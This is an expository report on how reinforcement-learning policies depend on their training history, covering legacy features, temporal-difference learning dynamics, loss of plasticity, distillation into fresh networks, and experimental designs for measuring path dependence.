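# Dependence of reinforcement-learning policies on their training history, and whether repeated distillation into fresh networks removes it

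## What it means for a policy to depend on its training history

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) and the next state. Nobody tells it which action was right. Sutton and Barto stress in their textbook that an action can affect the immediate reward, the next state and, through that state, all later rewards.

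The rule by which the agent turns what it observes into probabilities over actions is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. Training tries to raise the expected return, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) writes as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, if it then follows its current policy.

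In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. These weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, including the initial weights, so two runs of the same program with different seeds are two samples from the same random process.

Two such runs can earn the same reward and still differ in what they do and how they compute it. This is partly because of their training history, which is everything that happened before the final policy, including the initial weights, the order of data and tasks, the earlier policies and the experience they gathered. One proposed way to remove the influence of that history is policy distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the action probabilities of another, the teacher. *Policy Distillation*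 (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to compress game-playing agents into much smaller networks, but the student can also be a fresh network of the same size. In repeated distillation, the student replaces the teacher, resumes reinforcement learning and is later distilled into another fresh network. The main published method is Iterated Relearning (ITER), by Igl and colleagues.

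### A maze with two routes

In a five-by-five maze with a solid block in the middle, an agent starts at the bottom left and the goal is at the top right. It can go up the left side and then right, or right along the bottom and then up, and either route takes eight moves. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always goes up first and one that always goes right first both have a return of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ from the start.

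Luck mostly determines which route a run settles on. One run, while still moving more or less at random, may happen to reach the goal by the upper route. The update makes those moves slightly more likely, so the agent takes the upper route more often, collects more of its reward there, and strengthens the same moves again. By the end of training, it takes the upper route 99 times in 100 and has barely seen the bottom corridor since early on. A second run with a different seed may do the reverse, yet their reward plots look the same. If the upper corridor is then blocked, the first agent walks into the barrier while the second carries on as before.

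Real control tasks behave in a similar way. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) started three separately trained policies from the same state in a simulated cheetah-running task. One began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. Across 18 control tasks, separate runs of their baseline algorithms earned high returns but had very different action probabilities. Changing the algorithm to keep actions more random wherever two value estimates disagree cut this divergence by about two orders of magnitude at comparable return, which shows that the tasks did not require such large differences.

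### Path dependence and its strands

This report takes the term "path dependence" from Hebbar and Hubinger's LessWrong post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), which uses it for the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. For reinforcement learning, it is more useful to define the term narrowly, as the sensitivity of the trained policy to its training history when the final task is held fixed. Otherwise, the difference between an agent that learned chess and one that learned Go would trivially count as path dependence.

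Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes. With maximal path dependence, the circuits (sub-computations inside the network) that form early are never deleted, they vary from run to run, and the only way to predict the final network is to follow the order in which it learned things. With minimal path dependence, different runs give similar results, the order of learning does not matter, and late training often replaces clumsy early circuits with better ones. Hebbar and Hubinger take no firm view on which extreme is nearer the truth. They group eight properties under the name "path dependence" because they hypothesize that the properties are correlated, though they say they have not proved this. Four of these properties matter most for policies.

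Variance across runs, the most familiar, is how much the results differ when training is repeated with different seeds, both in behaviour on new inputs and in internal representation. Sensitivity to early interventions is whether the final model still shows the effect of a deliberate change made in the early or middle part of training, such as adding a few special examples. Stability of clusters applies when the possible outcomes fall into a few distinct groups, like the two routes of the maze. If the clusters are stable, further training returns the network to its old solution after a small push to the weights, but a large enough push moves it permanently to the other solution. Survival of circuits is whether circuits that formed early in training are still present at the end and serve the same function.

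Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, study a learning problem small enough to show both extremes in equations. In its simplest version the agent outputs a single number with some noise and has to learn the average, $b$. An effort penalty of strength $\alpha$ pulls $b$ towards zero, and a reward of strength $g$ pulls it towards a target $b_R$. If the reward gives useful feedback at any distance from the target, average learning follows

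$$b_t = e^{-\eta(\alpha+g)t}\, b_0 + \left(1 - e^{-\eta(\alpha+g)t}\right) b_*, \qquad b_* = \frac{g}{\alpha+g}\, b_R$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed. The starting point $b_0$ enters only through a factor that shrinks exponentially, so every run ends at $b_*$ and history washes out.

Suppose instead that the agent gets appreciable reward only close to the target. The expected return as a function of $b$ is then a broad hill around zero with a narrow bump near $b_R$, and if $g$ is large enough relative to $\alpha$, there are two separate peaks. A training run climbs whichever peak's slope it starts on. If it starts on the wrong one, the agent learns to make almost no effort, which the paper calls "quitting". A well-chosen curriculum (a planned change in the difficulty of the task or the amount of exploration during training) can steer the agent away from that outcome, which makes this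 a clear example of sensitivity to early intervention. Unlike the two routes of the maze, the two peaks have different returns, so the failure could at least be detected from the reward.

### Variation between seeds and chosen differences

Variance across runs and sensitivity to early interventions are easy to confuse, but they need different experiments. Researchers measure variance by repeating the same procedure with different seeds and looking at the spread of results. They measure sensitivity by changing one part of the training history, such as the order of two tasks, keeping the rest the same, and looking at what difference remains at the end.

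Either kind of dependence can be large while the other is small. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post described a small network trained on toy data, with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps and without it afterwards. Its decision boundary still differed from that of an unpenalised network after at least 5,000 further steps. The commenter argued that, without such an intervention, nearly every random initialisation could still lead to the same result. Another commenter accepted these facts but would not call them path dependence, because ordinary training never takes the unusual path. They disagreed only about the term, but their disagreement shows why a claim that training "is path dependent" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was measured.

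*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) isolates a chosen difference in training history unusually well, though in supervised learning (from labelled examples) rather than reinforcement learning. Pairs of networks began with identical weights. One network learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by 0.139, on a scale where zero means perfect agreement, and they gave different answers on about 3% of test images. In a separate set of five pairs that trained on the mixture for 50,000 updates, the representational difference was 0.190 at the end. Attributing all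 of the remaining difference to task order would require a baseline, such as pairs that learned the digits in the same order but from differently shuffled batches.

Such a yardstick matters more in reinforcement learning because results vary so much between seeds. Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, warned that even an average over several seeds can mislead. In a recent example, *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives on a measure of behavioural dependence, with three seeds each. The first objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the second gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, but runs under the first objective differ by as much as 0.18. With only one seed per objective, the comparison could have shown an effect in either direction.

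### The policy chooses the data it learns from

Commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post disagreed sharply about how common path dependence is. One unnamed commenter expected "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, arguing that results replicate. Neel Nanda offered evidence for this view: induction heads, the components with which language models continue a pattern from earlier in a text, appear suddenly and at about the same point in training across many model sizes. Nanda added that the timing seemed very sensitive to one detail of the architecture. RobertKirk answered that some training processes are path dependent and others probably are not, citing the variance between random seeds in "almost any RL paper". Kirk also noted that the other side has a heavy burden of proof, since it would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Hubinger,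 commenting as evhub, agreed that the answer varies with the training process and saw this as a point where one could intervene.

The replication argument seems to me too easily satisfied, since usually only the score replicates, and the maze shows that policies with equal scores can still differ.

Another unnamed commenter expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from a model's influence on its own training data. Models have this influence by default in reinforcement learning, but not in ordinary training on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the current policy determines which states the agent visits, and data from those states are then used to update the policy. The data therefore shift during training (non-stationarity), and shift differently in each run. In supervised learning, the seed may change the order of the examples, but the network has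 no effect on the examples themselves.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much this loop matters by breaking it. They trained two networks with the same architecture but different initial weights on the same batches in the same order. Only the active network chose actions, so the passive one learned entirely from the active one's data. The passive network generally failed to learn the games well. Across 57 Atari games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active one encountered. Giving the passive network the active network's learning targets closed only a small part of the performance gap. In a stricter test, the two networks started with identical, already trained weights, and the passive one then learned from data generated by the active one, whose weights were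 frozen. The passive network's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments covering 31 tasks, the same kind of failure in agents that learn a model of their environment and train inside it. In a maze, only the active agent, which collected its own data, reached the goal. Two other agents learned only from that data, one from the same batches in the same order and one from the whole record at once, and both strayed into places the data hardly covered. The median visit count along the path was 37 for the first and 54.5 for the second, against 650 for the active agent. The effect was smaller in *NFQ2.0* (2025), which replayed a recorded training run on the cart-pole task (balancing a pole on a moving cart) to a network with different initial weights and got a policy that differed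 only slightly.

The passive networks show that a stream of experience suits the network that produced it but can be a poor fit for another network of the same design. These experiments do not prove that two ordinary runs, each gathering its own data, must end with very different policies. The loop preserves the effects of early luck, as in the maze, but it also corrects mistakes, because an agent that overrates an action will try it and learn that it is worse than expected.

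### Three places where history can lie

Training history can affect how an agent acts in states it was trained on, how it acts in unseen states, and its representation, along with how easily it learns later. Evidence about one of these three effects does not apply to the others.

Actions on training states are what the agent does in situations it met during training, such as choosing between up and right at the maze's starting square. Both choices earn the same reward, so reward does not determine which one the agent learns. Hussing and colleagues' measure of consistency captures differences between policies in such choices because it compares action probabilities on the states that the trained policies visit.

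Agents that act the same in every state they trained on can still act differently in states they never saw. For example, two training runs might both settle on the upper route without ever entering the bottom corridor. If the two agents are then placed in that corridor, one may head for the goal and the other may turn back, because no reward ever shaped their behaviour there.

Two networks can choose the same actions in every present situation and still differ in their representations, the internal activations from which they compute their outputs. The difference may show only when the agent has to learn something new, such as after the goal moves, so the ease of later learning is considered together with the representation. Mutlu's digit networks show a small difference of this kind. New linear classifiers trained on the frozen representations with 50 labelled images per digit scored 0.58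 percentage points higher on average for the networks that had seen 0–4 first. With 500 images per digit, the gap was 0.09 points. The needed information was present in the networks after either history, but it was slightly easier to learn to use in those that had seen 0–4 first.

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the student in distillation usually learns from data that the teacher collected. A faithful student of the agent that goes up will therefore go up too, so the fresh network keeps that part of the history. Distillation could still change the representation and what the policy does in unseen states. But a student that does better in unseen environments may still depend on its teacher's history, since students of two different teachers could both improve and still disagree with each other.

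A policy's dependence on its training history affects how researchers can interpret the features they find inside the network. Suppose the first maze agent contains a unit that responds to the top-left corner. Solving the maze does not require detecting that corner, since the second agent solves it without ever going there. Other features may be left over from an early phase of training and survive because they are still usable (legacy features). Looking for the same feature in runs with other seeds is a sensible way to identify accidents of the seed, but not effects of what all the runs have in common. If every run went through the same tasks in the same order, a feature could appear in each of them because of that order, and only a run with a deliberately different history would show that the feature is unnecessary for the task.

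## How early training leaves a lasting mark on the network

Almost everything a network learns from can change even when the rules of its environment stay the same. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) name three main sources of this non-stationarity in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced ITER.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random and rarely gets far from where it starts, so its early data come mostly from states near the start. As the policy improves, the agent reaches states further away, and these make up a growing share of the network's training data.

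The true value function changes too, because it depends on the current policy. In the five-by-five maze, the starting square is worth about 0.48 to an agent that walks straight to the goal and much less to one that wanders. A network that had learned the wandering agent's values perfectly would be wrong about the same squares once the policy improved.

Value targets can change even when the policy and environment are fixed. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, $r + \gamma V(s')$, instead of using the full return. Using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping. Suppose that all estimates in the maze start at zero, the agent always takes the upper route, and each round of updates replaces every estimate on the route with its target. After one round, only the last square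 before the goal has a non-zero value, which is 1. After two rounds, the square before it has a value of 0.9. The starting square is eight moves from the goal, so its target is 0 for seven rounds and then jumps to 0.48.

All three kinds of change fade as training converges, but Igl and colleagues argued that the representation keeps a trace of them. This would be surprising, since neural networks are known for forgetting old data when they train on new data.

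### An image classifier with a bad start

Igl and colleagues first looked for a lasting effect of early training in supervised learning, because changing the data in reinforcement learning also changes how the agent explores, which would confuse the comparison. They trained each network for 2,500 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the training data in one of three ways for the first 1,000 epochs, then trained every network on the full dataset with correct labels for the last 1,500. The test images were the same throughout.

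In the "wrong labels" condition, every training image began with a randomly chosen incorrect label, and a fixed number of labels were corrected after each epoch. The "noisy labels" condition was the same, except that the incorrect labels changed every epoch, so there was nothing stable to memorise. In the "dataset size" condition, the labels were always correct, but the network began with a small fraction of the images and received more after each epoch. It trained on those images repeatedly to make as many updates per epoch as in the other conditions. The growing dataset loosely imitates an agent that reaches new states as it improves. The two label conditions imitate the errors of a learned value function, which can be consistently biased or fluctuate.

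| Data during the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

After training on the growing dataset (last row), the network misclassified about 5 more of the 50,000 training images than the undisturbed network (first row), and about 860 more of the 10,000 test images. Test accuracy had levelled off well before the end of training, so more training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

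This is path dependence in the narrow sense, and it appeared almost entirely on inputs the network had not trained on. But comparing seeds might not reveal such damage, because every reinforcement-learning agent trains on shifting data and all of them could be affected in much the same way.

Igl and colleagues call the effect "permanent", but they showed this only for a particular kind of training. They kept the learning rate (the size of each weight update) small and constant and left out batch normalisation, a common stabilising technique, because that was standard practice in reinforcement learning. Under these conditions, 1,500 clean epochs did not repair the network, but later work found a different kind of training that does.

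### The legacy feature hypothesis

To explain the damage, Igl and colleagues proposed that a network trained on new data tends to reuse features it already has instead of learning new ones. A feature here is an aspect of the input that the network has learned to respond to. If an old feature is good enough to keep the training error low, training does little to replace it, even if it generalises worse than one the network would have learned from the new data alone. They called this the legacy feature hypothesis.

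If a network reuses features it learned early in training, they should do the most damage when they are helpful for the final task but not ideal. Useless features should do no harm because the network will not reuse them, and reusing ideal features does no harm either.

Igl and colleagues tested this with a simpler experiment. They first trained a network for 700 epochs on a dataset whose quality or size depended on a fixed fraction $f$, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset. The fraction $f$ was the share of correct labels in the label conditions and the share of available images in the dataset-size condition. Varying $f$ from about 0.001 to 1 changed how useful the first-phase features were for the final task.

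To measure how useful the features were, they froze the network after the first phase, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer on the correct data. This layer could only combine the existing features linearly, so its test accuracy indicated how useful those features were. They repeated the test after the second phase to see how well the network had recovered.

The prediction held. When the first-phase features supported only about 30% accuracy, the network ended up nearly as accurate as one without the altered first phase. When they supported around 60%, final accuracy fell markedly, and as they came close to ideal, the drop disappeared again. The drop appeared under all three kinds of alteration, but at much smaller values of $f$ in the dataset-size condition. This makes sense because a modest share of correctly labelled images teaches a network far more on its own than when mixed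 with wrongly labelled ones.

The dip is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the damage comes mainly from "dead" units. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero and no learning signal passes through it, so it is dead. A network with many dead units has less capacity left to learn with. If dead units were the main cause, the networks whose first-phase data was nearly worthless should have had trouble recovering, because they had made many updates on it. They recovered almost completely, so Igl and colleagues concluded that the main cause could not be a loss of flexibility, whether from dead units or from saturation, a similar problem in units whose output levels off at a fixed maximum. The argument is indirect, because it relies on final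 accuracy and not on a count of dead units, but it is hard to see how dead units alone could produce a dip in the middle.

The hypothesis also predicts that, if legacy features are less general, the network will need more of them to tell all the inputs apart. To test this, Igl and colleagues built a matrix whose rows were the final network's representations of the 10,000 test images. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions along which the representations vary, each with a singular value that measures how strongly they vary. The network distinguishes images by a few features if a few singular values are large and the rest are close to zero, and by many if the values fall off slowly. As predicted, the values fell off more slowly in the networks with middling early features than in those with nearly useless or ideal ones.

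This second test is weaker evidence than the dip, because a network could spread its representation over many directions for other reasons, such as having memorised more individual images. The study did not track any particular feature from the first phase into the second, which would be the most direct evidence that old features survive. Fresh networks trained to copy the damaged networks' answers on the training images recovered the lost test accuracy, which gives some support to the view that the fault lies in the representation.

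### Temporal-difference learning fits jagged values first

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a different account, which concerns bootstrapped targets in particular. It begins with a value function stored as a table, with one independent entry per state, and a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and $R^\pi$ the expected reward in each state. In continuous time, temporal-difference learning changes the table according to

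$$\frac{dV_t}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P^\pi)V_t + R^\pi$$

The true values satisfy $V^\pi = R^\pi + \gamma P^\pi V^\pi$. Using this equation to eliminate $R^\pi$ shows that the error $E_t = V_t - V^\pi$ obeys $dE_t/dt = -(I-\gamma P^\pi)E_t$.

The next step is to break the error up into eigenvectors of $P^\pi$. Here an eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the states with a special property. If one replaces each state's number by the average over the states that may come next, the whole pattern is simply multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, the pattern hardly changes from one state to the next, so it is smooth. When $\lambda$ is negative, the pattern tends to flip sign at each step, so it is jagged. Since $P^\pi$ acts on an eigenvector as multiplication by $\lambda$, the part of the error along that eigenvector shrinks by the factor

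$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 96% ($e^{-0.0398}$) of the error in a smooth pattern with $\lambda = 0.99$ remains at $t = 2$, compared with about 5% ($e^{-2.99}$) for a jagged pattern with $\lambda = -0.5$. The smooth error takes until about $t = 150$ to shrink to 5%. Monte Carlo learning, which uses the full return instead of bootstrapping, shrinks all parts of the error by the same factor, $e^{-t}$, leaving about 14% at $t = 2$.

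A world with two rooms shows the consequence. At each step, the agent stays where it is with probability 1/4 and changes rooms with probability 3/4, and it collects a reward of 1 whenever it is in room A. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true values are close, about 50.3 for room A and 49.7 for room B, because an agent that starts in B will soon be in A. The pattern "both rooms equal" has $\lambda = 1$, and the pattern "A high, B low" has $\lambda = -0.5$. If both estimates start at zero, then at $t = 2$ they are about 1.31 and 0.67. The agent has nearly learned the difference between the rooms but has barely begun to learn the large value they share. At this point, room A appears to be worth about twice as much as room B, although its true value is just over 1% higher.

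The derivation assumes that $P^\pi$ has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, and it ignores how often the agent visits each state. If values are stored in a table, a distorted early estimate does no lasting harm, because later updates overwrite it. In a neural network, an update at one state also changes the output at others, which Lyle and colleagues call interference. Networks need interference to generalise, because training can improve the output for an unseen state only through updates at other states. But to fit jagged early targets, a network has to assign very different values to neighbouring states, which is easier if an update at one hardly affects the other. Early training therefore pushes the network towards treating each state separately, like a table. By the time the targets contain the smooth structure that would have helped it generalise, the network has become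 worse at spreading information between states.

Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on an ordinary value function. The networks interpolated badly between the states they had trained on. But when an update raises the values of both a state and its neighbour, it also raises the target for the next update, which can start a runaway loop. Weak interference between states can therefore make temporal-difference learning more stable.

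### Update rank on Atari and ProcGen

To see whether real agents become table-like, Lyle and colleagues introduced a measure called update rank. They sample $k$ transitions from the agent's stored experience. For each transition, they start from the same weights, make one update on that transition alone, and record how much the network's output changes at each of the $k$ sampled states. Each update gives one row of a $k \times k$ matrix. In a table, each update changes only its own entry, so the matrix is diagonal and its rank is $k$. If a single adjustable number determined all the values, every update would have the same effect up to scale, and the rank would be 1. A real network's matrix seldom has singular values of exactly zero, so update rank counts only those above a tenth of the largest. A network with a low update rank spreads what it learns across states, while one with a high update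 rank tends to memorise them separately.

On Atari games, the networks of value-based agents began with a low update rank, which rose considerably within about 5 million frames of play. In games with frequent rewards, the update matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table. Agents trained without any reward, however, kept a low rank, as the theory predicts, because their true value function is flat and the network has no sharp changes to fit. Both DQN, the standard deep value-based method, and a variant that predicts the whole distribution of returns followed this pattern.

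Lyle and colleagues compared value learning with policy learning on ProcGen, a set of sixteen games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on ten levels per game with two methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, used one network for both the policy and the value function. DAAC used a separate network for each. In every game, DAAC's value network had the highest update rank in at least the early stages of training. Keeping the value function's updates out of the policy network lowered the policy's update rank early in training in several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner.

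These measurements fit the theory, but they do not separate the effects of history from the demands of the final task. Real value functions have jumps. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the value drops sharply between states from which the car can reach the top directly and states from which it needs another swing. A network might need a fairly high update rank to represent such a function even if it had never seen a distorted target. Only the experiment with rapidly varying targets changed early training alone, and that was a small demonstration. The link between update rank and performance on new levels is also uncertain, since the benefit of distilling the trained agents varied greatly between games. Lyle and colleagues took this to mean that the link depends heavily on how a game generates its levels.

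### Loss of plasticity

Since then, most research on how training history harms networks has used the term "loss of plasticity", meaning a decline over training in a network's ability to learn from new data. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts a definition based on a probe task, in which plasticity is the fraction of the initial loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) that a fixed number of training steps can remove. If those steps reduce a network's loss on the probe task from 2.0 to 0.5, its plasticity is 75%. If the same number of steps later in training reduces the loss only from 2.0 to 1.5, its plasticity has fallen to 25%.

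Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, compare the network with a fresh one instead. Leaving out the part of their formula that covers repairs made during training, the loss of plasticity is

$$C = c\big(O(\theta)\big) - c\big(O(\theta^{\text{init}})\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights, $\theta^{\text{init}}$ for new random weights, $O$ for training on the new task, and $c$ for the loss afterwards. If $C$ is positive, the network's history has left it worse off than no history at all.

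In its narrower sense, loss of plasticity is a failure to fit new data. The damaged CIFAR-10 networks could still do this, ending with a training error of about 0.2%. Researchers therefore often distinguish trainability, the ability to reduce the training loss, from generalisability, the ability to perform well on unseen data. In the broader sense, which includes both, the CIFAR-10 damage is a measurable loss of generalisability, and legacy features are a proposed cause of it. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), similarly treats memorisation caused by unstructured early targets as a subtler form of "capacity loss", the inability to adapt to new target functions.

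Loss of plasticity and legacy features also look different inside the network. Klein and colleagues describe many studies in which performance declines as the representation collapses onto a few directions. In the experiment by Igl and colleagues, the damaged networks used more directions than the healthy ones. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, treats loss of plasticity as a trap in which training enters a restricted region of the space of possible weights and gradient descent cannot leave it. In this analysis, the compression into few directions that helps a network generalise on fixed data also leads it into the trap. A network with legacy features need not be trapped in this way. It may be able to change but stay as it is because its training error is already close to zero.

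### Later tests of the early accounts

The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, tested networks on four image datasets, with a different architecture for each. The networks began with as little as 10% of the images and up to half of the labels wrong, then trained on the complete, correct data. They reached nearly perfect training accuracy but did worse on test images than fresh networks, and the gap grew as the initial dataset became smaller or noisier. Lee and colleagues also reset the optimiser between the two phases, so its running averages could not have carried the history over. Methods designed to preserve trainability made the training loss fall faster but did not improve test accuracy, so preserving a network's ability to fit new data does not necessarily preserve its ability to generalise from that data.

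The steady worsening with smaller datasets need not contradict the dip that Igl and colleagues found, in which the very worst beginnings did little harm. Lee and colleagues never went below 10% of the images, and the dip for dataset size appeared at much smaller fractions. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) went down to 2%, still well above the smallest fractions in the two-phase experiment, and found more harm there than from the heavily corrupted images it also tested. Neither study therefore tests the most distinctive prediction of the legacy feature hypothesis, that the damage disappears again when the early features become useless.

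Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and then, often after much more training, suddenly begins to generalise. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues conjectured that the process by which a grokking network replaces its memorising features could also overwrite features left over from earlier data. They expected this process to depend on the effective learning rate, which is roughly the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. As weights grow during training, an update of the same size changes the network less, so old features become harder to replace.

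To test this, they trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. When they kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, the internal activations changed more, and all the networks reached the same final test accuracy whatever share of the data they had started with. Raising the learning rate without limiting weight growth worked less well. These results support the central idea of the legacy feature hypothesis, that the damage persists because training fails to replace old features, but they weaken the claim that the damage is permanent. A small, constant learning rate may largely explain why 1,500 clean epochs did not help in the original experiment, though nobody has rerun that experiment at a higher rate.

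The same treatment had mixed results in reinforcement learning. On Atari, agents that made few updates per step of play did about as well with repeated increases in the learning rate as with one gradual decrease. Agents that made many updates per step improved substantially when the learning rate rose and fell repeatedly early in training and then stayed constant. These scores came from the games the agents trained on, so they are evidence of how well agents learn, not how they behave in unseen environments.

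Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in unseen environments. Their PPO agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small grid mazes. Training went through ten rounds, and in one condition each round added 100 new mazes to the existing set, much like the growing dataset on CIFAR-10. An agent that kept its weights between rounds did worse on unseen mazes than one whose weights were completely reset before each round. In another condition, new mazes replaced the old ones, and the agent that kept its weights did worse on the training mazes as well. All the mazes came from the same random generator, so training first on a smaller sample of the same kind of task was enough to harm the agent's later performance.

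Across the remedies Juliani and Ash tried, larger weights and more dead units were both associated with worse performance. When they put five internal measurements into one statistical model, only the number of dead units predicted performance on unseen mazes. They acknowledge that these correlations do not establish a cause. Lee and colleagues found that neither the share of active units nor the size of the weights consistently tracked test accuracy. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues found that training settings that produced more dead units overall also led to more damage, but an increase in dead units after a start on less data did not reliably indicate a large gap in test accuracy. The dip in the two-phase experiment is still good evidence that dead units were not the main problem there, but they may matter more in reinforcement-learning runs that pass through many rounds of changing data.

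According to Klein and colleagues, the field has largely moved away from explanations based on early overfitting, including reused features, and towards properties that are easier to measure, such as dead neurons, growing weights and collapsing representations. This reflects a change of interest more than a refutation of the earlier explanations. None of the newer explanations has been established either. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) still describe the causal mechanisms as not clearly identified, even though many measurements correlate with loss of plasticity.

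The survey also describes a newer alternative to the temporal-difference account, the hypothesis that networks lose plasticity because they have to predict values with a large average, which makes their weights grow and distorts their features even when the targets do not change. In the two-room world, the shared value of about 50 that temporal-difference learning fits last is such an average. Both explanations could be right, with jagged targets doing harm early in training and large ones later.

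How far these findings apply to other training regimes depends partly on how abruptly the data change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the environment changes gradually. Reinforcement learning may therefore be less affected, since the policy usually shifts a little at a time, but the original CIFAR-10 alterations were also gradual, spread over 1,000 epochs, and still caused damage. Network size matters too. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that early data persistently impaired how well models fitted later data, in models of up to about a billion parameters, but that larger models were more robust. Its analysis of small networks suggests that this is because a network with spare capacity can learn the new data without changing the parameters it used for the early data.

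## How to measure dependence on training history

To test for path dependence, researchers need groups of agents that finish training on the same task after different histories. In the five-by-five maze, one group could first train with the upper corridor blocked and another with the bottom corridor blocked. Both would then train in the open maze for the same number of steps. Any difference between the groups at the end comes from either the early blockage or chance.

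*PATH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, puts the idea into a formula. If $H$ is an ordered history of tasks and $q$ is a fixed probe task, the expected performance of the agent $A_H$ that went through that history is

$$P_q(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(y, q) \mid A_H\big]$$

where $y$ is the agent's response and $\rho$ scores it. Performance is path dependent if $P_q(H)$ varies with the content and order of $H$. Because the two maze groups earn the same reward, $\rho$ has to describe how the agent acts, for instance by being 1 if it takes the upper route and 0 otherwise.

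The groups should differ in only one part of their training history. If one group trains on an earlier task while the other starts directly on the final one, the first group also gets more training, so it is better to give both an early stage of the same length. In the digit experiment described earlier, the two early tasks differed in both labels and images, so Mutlu ran a control in which both tasks had the same labels and one set of images was a rotated version of the other. Across five pairs, the networks again came to behave alike while their representations stayed different.

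The groups should also earn the same reward on the final task. It is safer to check that the difference between them lies within an acceptable margin chosen in advance than to rely on finding no significant difference, because a few noisy runs can hide a large one. Agents that miss the margin still belong in the results. If an early stage prevents some agents from mastering the final task, it has had a lasting effect, and leaving those agents out would hide it.

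### Separating history from chance

Let $Z$ be any measurement of a finished agent, such as how often it takes the upper route, and let $o$ be its history. The law of total variance splits the variation in $Z$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid o)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_o\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid o]\big)$$

Variation between runs consists of the average spread among runs with the same history and the spread of the averages for different histories. An experiment with only one run per history cannot separate the two.

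Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, applied this to supervised networks that predict where road users will go. The networks learned four road layouts one after another, in all 24 possible orders, with four training algorithms and three runs of each combination (288 runs). The researchers measured the error on each layout just after the network learned it, and how that error changed later. The order of the layouts accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in these measures, and the choice of algorithm for less than 4%.

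Nearly all of the order effect came from which task was first. The smallest task had 5,378 training records, while the others had 50,905 to 134,269. Networks that began with the smallest task had an average error of 21.5 metres after the first stage, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for networks that began with another task. By the end of training, however, these networks had an average error of 1.28 metres over all four tasks, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.52 metres of the others. So a large effect of order during training does not always last. The final errors don't cleanly test path dependence either, because the 24 orders also end on different tasks.

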